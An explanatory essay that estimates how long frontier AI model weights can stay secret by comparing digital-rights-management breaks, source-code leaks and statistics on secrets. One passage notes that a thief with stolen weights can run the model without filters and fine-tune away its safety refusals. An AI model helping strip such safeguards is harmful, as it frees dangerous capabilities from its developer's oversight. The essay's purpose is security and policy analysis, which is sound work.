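# How long can frontier AI model weights stay secret? The evidence from past digital leaks

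## What are model weights, and what would it mean to lose them?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers. Its developer starts with a design, called the architecture, that specifies how numbers flow through a network of simple calculations, and fills the network with random values. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the values many times, each time so that the network predicts the text slightly better. The final values are the model's weights, or parameters. They hold what the model learned, and they are stored on disk, usually as a set of files, which a computer can copy like any others.

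Some developers publish the file. These models have open weights, but that does not make them open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the recipe for the training data. Other developers keep the weights closed and let customers query the model over the internet without giving them the file. The leading frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached at the time, have closed weights. How long those weights can stay secret is uncertain, because the industry is young and a company that loses its weights has reasons not to disclose the loss. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older digital secrets, such as copy-protected films, private source code and governments' hacking tools.

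### What a copy is good for

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to training. Someone who copies the finished file gets the model without paying for those inputs. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU is the type of chip used for training) and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million.

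At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral has put a model of this size on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Transferring 2 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Rounding each weight to a single byte halves the time but loses some quality. RAND counts the size as a help to the defender, since terabytes in transit are easier to notice or block than a short document.

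According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model, computing power and the architecture. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. The chips need enough memory to hold the weights, so a 2-terabyte model takes at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes each. A mid-sized company could afford that, but serving millions of users would take far more.

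It is harder to judge how much a thief would be held back by not knowing the architecture. In an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant pointed out that a weights file normally lists every block of numbers with its size and often a descriptive name, which can tell an engineer a good deal about the architecture. Another guessed that a thief with only this list would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished tricks the developer had used, and recalled that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and a working but faulty version. These are guesses by forum users, and the range is so wide that it is barely an estimate. But the forum users and RAND agree that the architecture is a much smaller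 secret than the weights, that more people need to know it, and that a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach the code that runs them. The thief would still need skilled staff, which would stop a lone amateur but hardly slow a state or a rival company.

A thief who has the weights is also free of the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, keep logs and ban users, and it trains the model to refuse dangerous questions. The thief can run the model without the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both methods for open-weight models, and they work the same way on a stolen one. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026),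 even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safety training, and programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs cannot prevent this. One reason may be that safety training changes so little of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model. It proposes filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that attackers may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a thief could study the same model that the company is still selling.

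### What else a developer can lose

Weights are one of several secrets behind a model. Source code is the set of programs that train and run the model. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building better models, and they are much harder to protect because they exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues said that some of the most valuable insights could get out in a casual conversation at a party (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). A model's weights can number a trillion, which is far too many to pass on in conversation.

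The two kinds of theft also give the thief different things. Stolen weights provide what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen insight can't be run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would not have had a working chatbot, but would have gained a lasting advantage in building them. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because anyone who holds the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

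Customers also see the model's outputs, and training a second model on those outputs (distillation) copies abilities without copying weights. A developer can therefore lose its lead even if its weights stay secret.

### Two kinds of loss and three clocks

In a public leak, anyone who looks for the file can get it. The owner usually finds out fast, but this hardly helps. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public can download it. In a silent theft, someone obtains a copy and hides the fact. Fewer people get the model, but they may be the most capable and hostile ones, and the owner keeps planning as if the weights were still secret.

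Because a theft can go unnoticed, it helps to distinguish three periods: the time until the first loss (the containment time), the time until the owner or the public learns of the loss, and the time until the file is no longer worth stealing. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, an intruder copies it in June, free models of equal ability appear in December, and the company finds traces of the break-in the following March. The containment time was five months, and the intruder had an advantage for six months. The company learned of the loss fourteen months after finishing the model, when it no longer mattered much. A historian relying only on the March announcement would put the containment time at fourteen months, nearly three times the true figure.

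Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays valuable, which can be weeks or years. The term also suits weights. Mozilla puts open models about four months behind closed ones on average, which suggests that weights have a short shelf life for most purposes. But shelf life also depends on who steals them. A rival developer loses interest once its own model is as good, while a criminal group with no model of its own can use the stolen weights until something comparable is free to download.

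### How to count secrets that have not leaked

In an invented example, ten companies each create one secret file on the same day. Four of the files leak, after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. At 30 months the other six have not leaked, and somebody wants to know how long such files stay secret.

An estimate of how long files stay secret should count all the time companies have kept them secret, including files that haven't been lost. The four lost files account for 60 months and the six surviving ones for 180, which makes 240 months, or 20 years. Four losses in 20 years give a yearly loss rate of 0.2, the expected number of losses per year of keeping a file secret. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. If it stays constant, the share of files still secret after *t* years is e^(−0.2*t*), and the half-life, the time until half the files are lost, is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about three and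 a half years. Averaging the four known containment times gives only 15 months because it leaves out the six companies that have already kept their files secret for longer. Leaving them out of the rate calculation gives four losses in 5 years, a rate of 0.8 and a half-life of ten months. Six of the ten files are still secret at 30 months, but at a rate of 0.8 only one or two should be.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimates how long real secrets lasted. It uses data RAND obtained on 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws for which no public fix exists. For 127 of them, RAND could establish when the exploit's life began and whether outsiders had since discovered the flaw. The study treats the undiscovered ones as "censored", the term in medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The average life was 6.9 years and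 the median was 5.07. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant rate of discovery with the same average would give a median of 4.8 years, so the simple formula fits reasonably well. These figures do not carry over to weights. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that their exploits mostly died because someone rewrote the software or, less often, found the same flaw independently, and nobody will independently arrive at the same trillion numbers that make up a model's weights.

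Even careful work can easily overlook secrets that have stayed hidden. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled secrets shared by a group, giving each person a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year. For *N* people, this produces a yearly exposure rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. (Grimes later noted in a correction that the exponential formula for exposure over time holds only while *N* stays constant.) The values of *p* came from three exposed scandals, including the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed in 2013. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might make *p* too high, but argues that other assumptions, such as generous head counts, push it down. They may, but the values of *p* from the three cases still differ sixtyfold. For a secret that 1,000 people share, the lowest value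 implies a half-life of about 170 years and the highest about three.

Examples of secrets that have never leaked are hard to collect because a kept secret makes no news, and their absence makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. Hathaway (2021), in *Secrecy's End*, gives a famous example, the formula for Coca-Cola. Undetected theft has the opposite effect, because a stolen file appears to be still secret if its owner suspects nothing.

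### Swire's declining half-life

Peter Swire, a legal scholar who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's disclosures, popularized the phrase "half-life of secrets". In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, published by Just Security in 2015, he argued that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out well before that. The 25-year figure comes from American classification rules, which release documents after 25 years by default, on the assumption that an agency can keep a secret for decades.

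Swire gives three causes. First, computers and the internet have made it easier to spread secrets and to piece them together. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to find a publisher for the Pentagon Papers, whereas WikiLeaks could post files without asking a newspaper, and amateur astronomers now track spy satellites. Second, the people who run the computers have changed. Contractors have replaced employees who stayed for thirty years, and many technologists dislike secrecy. None of the intelligence officials Swire spoke to considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company estimated that over 90 per cent of its staff did. Third, spying has become easier for its targets to detect. Cold War listening posts sat passively outside enemy territory, but agencies now break into the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use.

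Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, told Temple-Raston (2013), in *Secrets Just As Hard To Maintain As Privacy In Digital Age*, that an employee could walk out with a building's worth of information on a keychain. He also said that a document that a thousand people can access is in an important sense no longer secret. Hathaway reports that more than 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2019.

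The essay is thin evidence of a trend. Swire doesn't calculate a half-life for 2015 or any earlier date. He argues from spectacular exposures, such as the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and doesn't account for secrets that were kept. David Alan Grier, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, replied in IEEE-USA InSight that the half-life might not be literally true and was useful mainly as an image. A reader of Schneier's blog post *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) objected that people who keep secrets adapt too, so the advantage passes back and forth.

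The causes are more persuasive than the trend, and most of them apply to weights. A weights file is as easy to copy as a cable, though copying it takes longer. AI developers hire from the same pool of technologists, but an opinion about Snowden is weak evidence of how often such people leak. The point about spying also has a parallel. A company could keep its weights offline, much as the Cold War agencies kept their distance from their targets, but it earns money from them only while they are running on machines that answer customers over the internet.

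## How long have the locks on films, music and games held?

For about thirty years, film studios, record labels and games publishers have tried to sell digital files that people can use but not copy. The technical locks they use are called digital rights management, or DRM. We can usually tell how long a lock held, because attacks can begin the day the product goes on sale and pirates usually announce a break as soon as they have one.

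Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people who trust each other from a third who lacks the key. Encryption on a DVD has to let the buyer watch the film but stop them from copying it. The disc holds the scrambled film and the player holds the key needed to play it, so the buyer owns both. The manufacturer can only hide the key, in a chip or in tangled code, from someone who has unlimited time and privacy and can buy a second player if the first one burns out. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, likens the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. PC security normally protects the owner from outsiders, whereas a games console has to protect its maker's secrets from the owner.

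### Why one copy is enough

In 2002 Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that such locks would always leak. They used "darknet", which now usually means hidden websites, for all the ways people pass copies to each other, from swapped cassettes to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely sold item in a form they can copy, that users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link users. It follows that a single expert can supply everyone else, who need no skill.

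The first assumption is less bold than it sounds. Suppose each of a million customers has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting an unlocked copy. Grimes's arithmetic for people who share a secret then puts the chance that all of them fail at about one in 22,000. This treats the customers' attempts as independent, which they are not, since a lock without a flaw would stop every customer. But it shows that a publisher gains little by stopping almost all of them.

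A darknet needs a way to put new items in, a network to carry them, devices that can play them, a way to search and somewhere to store the copies. DRM affects only the first of these, so how much a lock achieves also depends on the network. Biddle and colleagues thought that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly, while a weak lock would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated circles. They also introduced a test for the lock itself, "break once, break everywhere". A lock fails the test if someone who defeats one player or program can share a method that defeats all the others.

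They had little data. They wrote that existing systems had typically held for months to years, but had mostly protected things that few people wanted or that anyone could get unlocked elsewhere. Music is the clearest example. Compact discs, on sale since 1982, are not encrypted, so pirates could copy a song from the CD even if the download was locked. Apple still locked the songs in its iTunes store when it opened in April 2003. By November a free program could capture them after iTunes had unlocked them for playing, and in 2009 Apple stopped locking songs.

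### The record

For a DRM lock, the containment time starts when the product reaches the public and ends with the first public break.

| Lock | Introduced | First public break | Time held | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD films) | November 1996 | October 1999 | 2 years 11 months | Hackers took a key from a software player |
| HDCP (cable from player to screen) | February 2000 | September 2010 | 10 years 7 months | Someone published the master key |
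| First Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Secret start-up code crossed the internal wiring unencrypted |
| FairPlay (iTunes songs) | April 2003 | November 2003 | 7 months | A program captured songs after unlocking |
| StarForce (the PC game *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*) | March 2005 | May 2006 | 14 months | Crackers altered the game |
| AACS (HD DVD, then Blu-ray) | March 2006 | December 2006 | 9 months | A software player left keys in memory |
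| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months | A USB device let the console run copied games |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | A researcher disturbed the chip's power supply |
| Denuvo, first version (PC games) | 2014 | 2014 | About 1 month | Crackers altered the game |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | The permanent start-up code had a flaw |
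| Denuvo (*Resident Evil Requiem*) | February 2026 | Same day | 1 hour | A bypass deceived the lock |
| Denuvo (*Pragmata*) | April 2026 | April 2026 | Minus 2 days | A bypass deceived the lock |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample. A table of breaks leaves out the many games with Denuvo that went uncracked for years.

CSS, the scrambling system on DVDs, used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. Each maker of players had its own key, and every disc carried a copy of its disc key locked for each maker, so any single player key opened every disc. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people who remain anonymous released DeCSS, a free program that unscrambled DVDs. They had a key from a software player whose maker had failed to hide it. Biddle and colleagues treat CSS as the model of a lock that breaks everywhere at once, and recall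 that people printed the code on T-shirts. They also note that the break came very soon after home computers and connections became able to handle films. CSS may have lasted part of its three years only because people had little use for copied DVDs.

The designers of AACS, the successor to CSS for high-definition discs, corrected both faults. They lengthened the keys to 128 bits, too long for anyone to guess, and let the licensing body revoke a leaked player key so that the player could not open later discs. AACS lasted about a quarter as long as CSS, although nobody broke its cipher. In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 published a program for copying HD DVDs, using keys that users could find in a computer's memory while a software player was showing the film. Copying of Blu-ray discs, which had gone on sale in June 2006, followed in January 2007. In February another hacker found a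 key that worked for every disc then on sale. The licensing body revoked the leaked keys in April, but this could not protect discs people already owned. In May, about a week before the first discs with a replacement key reached the shops, hackers claimed to have extracted that key too, from an advance copy.

HDCP encrypts the picture on its way from the player to the television. The table's figure of ten and a half years is the time until its master key leaked publicly, but someone could have secretly obtained the key years earlier. In 2001 a group of cryptographers that included Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that each device's secret numbers followed from its public identifier by a linear rule, the same for all devices. Anyone who extracted the secrets of about forty devices could calculate the master key and then make valid keys at will. The master key appeared on the internet in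 September 2010, and Intel, which had developed the system, confirmed that it was genuine. Pirates had little reason to attack HDCP, since they could copy the film straight from the disc.

Hackers got Sony's private key for the PlayStation 3 from the signatures on Sony's own products, without breaking into the company. The console ran only programs that carried Sony's digital signature, and making a signature requires the private key, a single large number that Sony kept secret. In the scheme Sony used, each signature satisfies the equation *s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*, with all arithmetic done modulo a known number. The signature contains *r* and *s*, and anyone can compute *h* from the program. That leaves two unknowns, the private key *d* and a number *k* that has to be random and fresh every time. Sony reused the same *k*, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns,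 which can be solved with school algebra. The hacker group fail0verflow explained this at a conference in Berlin in December 2010, four months after a USB device had first let owners play copied games.

The group also disputed that the console had resisted attack for four years. Sony had at first let owners install Linux, a free operating system, so skilled hobbyists could already run their own software and had no need to attack the console. Sony dropped the feature from new models in September 2009 and removed it from older ones in April 2010. The lock held for about a year, counting from September 2009.

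### Denuvo

Ordinary PCs have no special chip in which to hide a game's key. Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name, instead builds checks into the game's own program, which runs only on a computer the buyer has activated. Crackers have to find and disable these checks, then repeat most of the work for the next game. Denuvo was therefore fairly resistant for a long time to what Biddle and colleagues call "break once, break everywhere".

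How long Denuvo's lock on games has held has gone up and down. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers needed about a month for the first version in 2014, and an upgraded version then held them off for about a year and a half. By 2017 release-day cracks were normal again. A reader commenting on Schneier (2017), *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, called a lock that lasts one day worse than useless. In 2018 another layer of disguise stretched the work to weeks or months per game. From 2020 to 2025 apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were cracking current versions, and the vast majority of games stayed uncracked. The lock's success in those years therefore depended heavily on how much time those two people spent cracking it.

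In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a working demonstration, with documentation, of a general method for bypassing Denuvo. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false answers. Tom's Hardware distinguishes this from a crack, which removes or disables the lock in the game's code. A bypass leaves the game mostly unchanged and can be adapted to other games with little extra work, but the user has to switch off important Windows security features to run it. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* running an hour after its release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* describes a bypassed copy of *Pragmata* circulating two days before launch, and a claim on a popular cracking forum that every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets had by then been cracked or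 bypassed.

Proper cracks have sped up as well. Voices38 took about a month to crack *Pragmata*, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). The game's containment time was therefore minus two days for people willing to lower their computer's defences and about a month for everyone else. In *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, Van der Sar counted five cracks by voices38 on a single day in September 2026, shortly before Denuvo sued over 26 games. Denuvo still did not know who voices38 was by late November, according to Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026).

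### What a temporary lock is worth

Publishers kept paying for Denuvo even though they knew from experience that it would often fail. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, worked out why in a study for the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He examined 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam does not publish sales figures, so he used the number of new user reviews and the number of people playing instead, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains.

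Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games is difficult because the games might differ in other ways. If crackers went for the most popular titles first, cracked games could sell well despite piracy, hiding the harm. Volckmann therefore checked whether anything about a game predicted how soon it would be cracked. Price and user ratings did not, according to heise online's *Games*, and TechSpot reports that genre and style of play did not either. As long as crackers took an interest in a game at all, the timing of the crack seemed random. That let Volckmann treat the timing almost as an experiment and compare the sales of cracked games with those of similar games whose locks still held.

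A crack in the week of release cost a game about 20 per cent of its total revenue, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). A crack after six weeks cost about 5 per cent, and one after twelve weeks almost nothing. The first two figures imply that the loss halves for every three weeks the lock holds. At that rate, the loss at week twelve would be just over 1 per cent, which is consistent with the reported figure. Most of the benefit comes early, since holding for the first three weeks saves a publisher about 10 per cent of revenue and the next three weeks save another 5.

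The press reports disagree about what a further figure of 15 per cent measures. heise online gives it as the average loss of revenue for cracked games over the first twelve weeks, and TechSpot as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games. On either reading Denuvo protected revenue, before subtracting the publisher's fee to Denuvo and any sales lost to players who dislike it. Reviews are an imperfect measure of sales, and Volckmann had to take crackers' interest in a game as given, though it may depend on the game's popularity. The data stop three years before the hypervisor bypass, so they provide little evidence on whether Denuvo is still worth buying.

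The finding conflicts with one part of the darknet argument. Biddle and colleagues expected that vendors would probably earn more from unlocked files, because a locked song is strictly less useful than the pirated one and extra security only drives buyers away. For a new game, the opposite is true for about three months, because there is no pirated version to compete with. After that, Volckmann agrees with them. He sees "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*, and recommends that publishers remove it, which several already do.

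### The locks that lasted

Until the 2010s, consoles had a dismal record of keeping out pirated games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) told a security conference that people had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games, until the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4, which had survived for nearly six years. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because by early 2018 hackers were running copied games on consoles whose owners had put off updates. But the Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013, had no serious break until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented one at the RE//verse conference.

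Gaasedelen's own summary, in RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), explains why it took so long. Microsoft protected each layer of the console's software separately and tied the layers to keys that changed with updates, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt the next, or the games released after it. The one exception was the short program that starts the security processor, which is burned into the chip and can never change. Microsoft kept it to about 19 kilobytes of executable code, small enough for engineers to check very carefully. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the defences around it, including random delays that make an attack hard to time. Gaasedelen got through by disturbing the chip's power supply at exact moments so that it skipped instructions. Finding those moments took from around 100,000 to millions of restarts. The attack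 works only on early models. Weston (2018) said in the conference talk *Hardening With Hardware* that Microsoft had added protection against this kind of interference to a later model, the Xbox One X.

The first Xbox, like the Xbox One, kept its secret in a chip, but it sent the secret to the processor unencrypted along internal wiring. Andrew Huang, then a graduate student, read it off with home-made equipment. The Nintendo Switch also had permanent start-up code like the Xbox One's, but the code contained a mistake that Nintendo could not correct on consoles it had already sold. In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) took the Switch as evidence that locks always fail against an attacker who holds the machine, even one with almost no money. The Xbox One's lock failed too, but only after twelve years.

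Engineering only partly explains why some locks lasted, though. Attackers had less reason to break the Xbox One because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, and most of the console's games also came out for PC, where they were easier to pirate. The PlayStation 3's Linux option similarly reduced the incentive to attack that console until Sony withdrew it. HDCP was poorly designed, but its master key stayed out of public view for a decade because pirates had a better way to get the same films. Many people wanted Denuvo broken between 2020 and 2025, but hardly any could do it, and cracking one game left the others locked. The long-lived locks thus had few capable attackers with a reason to try. The two that deserve credit for their design, the Xbox One and Denuvo in those years, also prevented one successful attack from unlocking everything else.

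### From discs to model weights

A developer that ships weights to customers has the same problem as a film studio selling discs. The customer's machine has to unlock the weights to run the model, so both the weights and the key are on hardware the developer doesn't control. Google, for example, puts a small model called Gemini Nano on Android phones and offers its larger Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings. For weights sent to millions of phones, the record of DRM is a very direct precedent. It suggests that they would stay secret for months to a few years, unless the phone's chip is as well built as the Xbox One's.

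Servers at a customer's site are a milder case. There may be dozens of customers instead of millions, the developer knows who they are, and a bank has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous hobbyist. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to companies were in less danger because companies mostly try to stay within the law. But a frontier model runs on ten or more large chips, which leaves more wiring to guard than in a console with a single main processor. The developer also cannot copy the Xbox One's best feature, changing keys that kept future games safe after a break. A model is delivered whole, so anyone who unlocks it once has all of it. A new key would protect only the next model, just as revocation in AACS protected only later discs.

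A lock that holds for only six months could still be worth having. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, weights that stay locked for six months have probably earned most of the money they ever will, much like a game that goes uncracked for its first twelve weeks.

The record is much weaker evidence for weights that never leave the developer's servers. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to things sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. A customer who sends questions to a model over the internet has no locked file to work on. Gaasedelen could restart his own console as often as he liked with nobody watching, which an intruder in a data centre cannot do. Two of the keys that got out, the PlayStation 3 private key and the HDCP master key, were never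 in any product, but mathematical weaknesses let outsiders calculate them from what the companies had shipped. A similar mistake could reveal something about a model, but these keys were tiny compared with a model's weights, which may number a trillion.

Thieves going after frontier weights could also have far more resources. Most of the people who broke these locks were hobbyists or students with little money, whereas frontier weights would interest intelligence services, which can pay for a break-in or recruit someone on the staff. Game source code is a closer equivalent to weights on a server than anything the games industry sells, because studios keep it on their own machines and never ship it to customers.

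## How long has private source code stayed private?

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. Customers usually receive only a version converted into machine instructions, while the source stays on its owner's computers, as a frontier model's weights do. Source code is harder to guard than weights in one way, because programmers work on it every day and keep copies on ordinary office computers, while few employees need a copy of the weights. A fraction of a program's source can also be useful to a thief, but a tenth of a model's weights is practically useless.

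The American games studio Valve had been working on *Half-Life 2* for about four years when an intruder copied the game's source code in September 2003. Valve co-founder Gabe Newell described the break-in in a post quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Game code stolen and posted on line*. Someone had been reading his email since about 11 September, and his computer soon started to behave oddly. Valve established this email access by comparing mail server traffic with his travel schedule. According to GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 source leaked*, the intruder also installed keystroke recorders on several Valve computers to collect passwords. The code was already on the web when Valve confirmed the theft, about two weeks after it happened.

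Two later leaks hit much larger companies. In October 2021 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted the source code of Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service. Twitch blamed an error in a server configuration change. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that it remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The group then published the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game graphics.

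The table lists these thefts alongside seven other cases. The last column shows the time from the first known loss until the owner or the public learned of it.

| Secret | Secret since | First known loss | Who held it | How it got out | Delay before the loss became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix | 1973 (version in the C language) | 1977 or soon after (4 years or more) | AT&T, licensed universities and their students | Readers photocopied a textbook | Little |
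| RC4 cipher | 1987 | September 1994 (7 years) | RSA Data Security and its licensees | Anonymous post, perhaps after reverse engineering | Hours after the post |
| TETRA radio ciphers | 1996 | By early 2022 (about 26 years) | Radio makers and others under confidentiality agreements | Researchers extracted them from a second-hand radio | About 18 months |
| *Half-Life 2* | 1999 | September 2003 (4 years) | One games studio | An intruder recorded passwords | 2 weeks |
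| Windows 2000 (part) | 2000 | By February 2004 (under 4 years) | Microsoft and many partners | Apparently from a partner's computer | Unknown, up to 3½ years |
| Windows XP | 2001 | By September 2020 (up to 19 years) | Microsoft, partners and governments | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps years |
| Symantec security software | About 2006 (these versions) | 2006 (a year or less) | One company | Attack on its servers | About 6 years |
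| Twitch | 2011 | October 2021 (10 years) | One company | Server configuration error | Days |
| NSA exploit "EpMe" | 2013 or earlier | 2014 (a year or more) | The NSA | Unknown | About 6 years |
| Nvidia DLSS | 2018 | February 2022 (3½ years) | One company | An extortion group broke in | Days |

### Copies in other hands

AT&T's Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and AT&T licensed it to universities as a trade secret. Doug McIlroy, who worked on Unix, recalled in an exchange reposted by Wesley Parish that the company's lawyers made sure the staff knew it was a trade secret. Cole (2025) writes in *Trade Secrets and Copyrights* that the first outside copy went to Columbia University soon after October 1973. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes an early university licence, which had a $150 administrative fee and forbade the university to disclose the software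 or its "methods and concepts" except to employees and students who needed them.

John Lions, who taught computing in Australia, used that exception. *On the Early History and Impact of Unix* recounts that he first gave his class a few extracts, but the students complained that they could not understand any part without seeing the whole core of the system. Lions then printed a large part of the source in one booklet and his explanations in another. Western Electric, the AT&T company that owned the code, insisted that only holders of a licence for that edition of Unix could see the booklets. By then photocopiers were cheap, and Publishers Weekly (1999) describes barely legible fifth- and sixth-generation copies that became prized heirlooms. People were still copying the commentary in 1990. In *Lions commentary*, Reid (1990) replied to someone whose local print shop had refused to duplicate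 a borrowed copy. The licence let students read the code, but AT&T had no practical way to control what they did with the booklets.

On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 were on the internet. Microsoft (2004) said that nobody had breached its own network. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (eWeek, 2004) reported that the 30,915 files were dated 25 July 2000 and had apparently come from a Linux computer at Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner since 1994. The security researcher Chris Wysopal told eWeek that someone had probably left the code on a badly configured machine, though an elaborate frame-up was possible. Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported that the files were a small portion of Windows and could not produce a running copy. Nobody has established when the files were taken, so the theft could have happened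 at any time in the three and a half years before Microsoft learned of the leak.

In September 2020, someone posted much of the source code for Windows XP on 4chan. The poster claimed that hackers had been passing it around privately for years. If so, the table's figure of nineteen years for XP is far too high.

RSA Data Security kept the RC4 cipher, a method for scrambling data, secret for seven years. Ron Rivest designed it in 1987, and according to *Other Stream Ciphers and Real Random-Sequence Generators*, a chapter of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, outsiders could see the details only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. On 9 September 1994 someone posted the code anonymously to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. Simple tests showed that it was genuine, and Mark Chen wrote at the time in *Pandora's Mailbox* that the secret was gone within hours. RSA still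 claimed that RC4 was a trade secret. A few days later, a mocking post by Sterndark (1994) attributed the leak to reverse engineering, meaning that someone had worked out the method from the machine instructions in a finished product. If that is right, every customer with such a product held the secret, much as every owner of a DVD player held a key. RC4 is short enough to print on a page, so one person could recover all of it from a product. A licensee could equally have leaked it.

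### Thefts that took years to surface

In January 2012 a hacker called YamaTough claimed to have the source code of Norton Antivirus, made by the American security company Symantec. Symantec first said that the hackers had code for two older business products and that the breach was at a third party, according to Silicon UK's *Symantec Products' Source Code Stolen In Unnoticed 2006 Breach*. About two weeks later it admitted that someone had stolen the code for several products from its own servers in 2006. Symantec had looked into an incident that year, but its findings were "inconclusive", according to Dark Reading's *Six-Year-Old Breach Comes Back To Haunt Symantec* (2012).

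Symantec told SecurityWeek that the stolen code dated from 2006 and played down the danger because of its age. The exception was pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely, which Symantec warned customers to stop using until patches were ready. The hackers then posted code for pcAnywhere and Norton Internet Security, and Symantec confirmed to SecurityWeek that it was genuine. The six-year-old code was still dangerous because parts of it were still in use. Weights lose their value much faster, so a company that fails to notice a theft for even one year may miss most of the period in which they are valuable.

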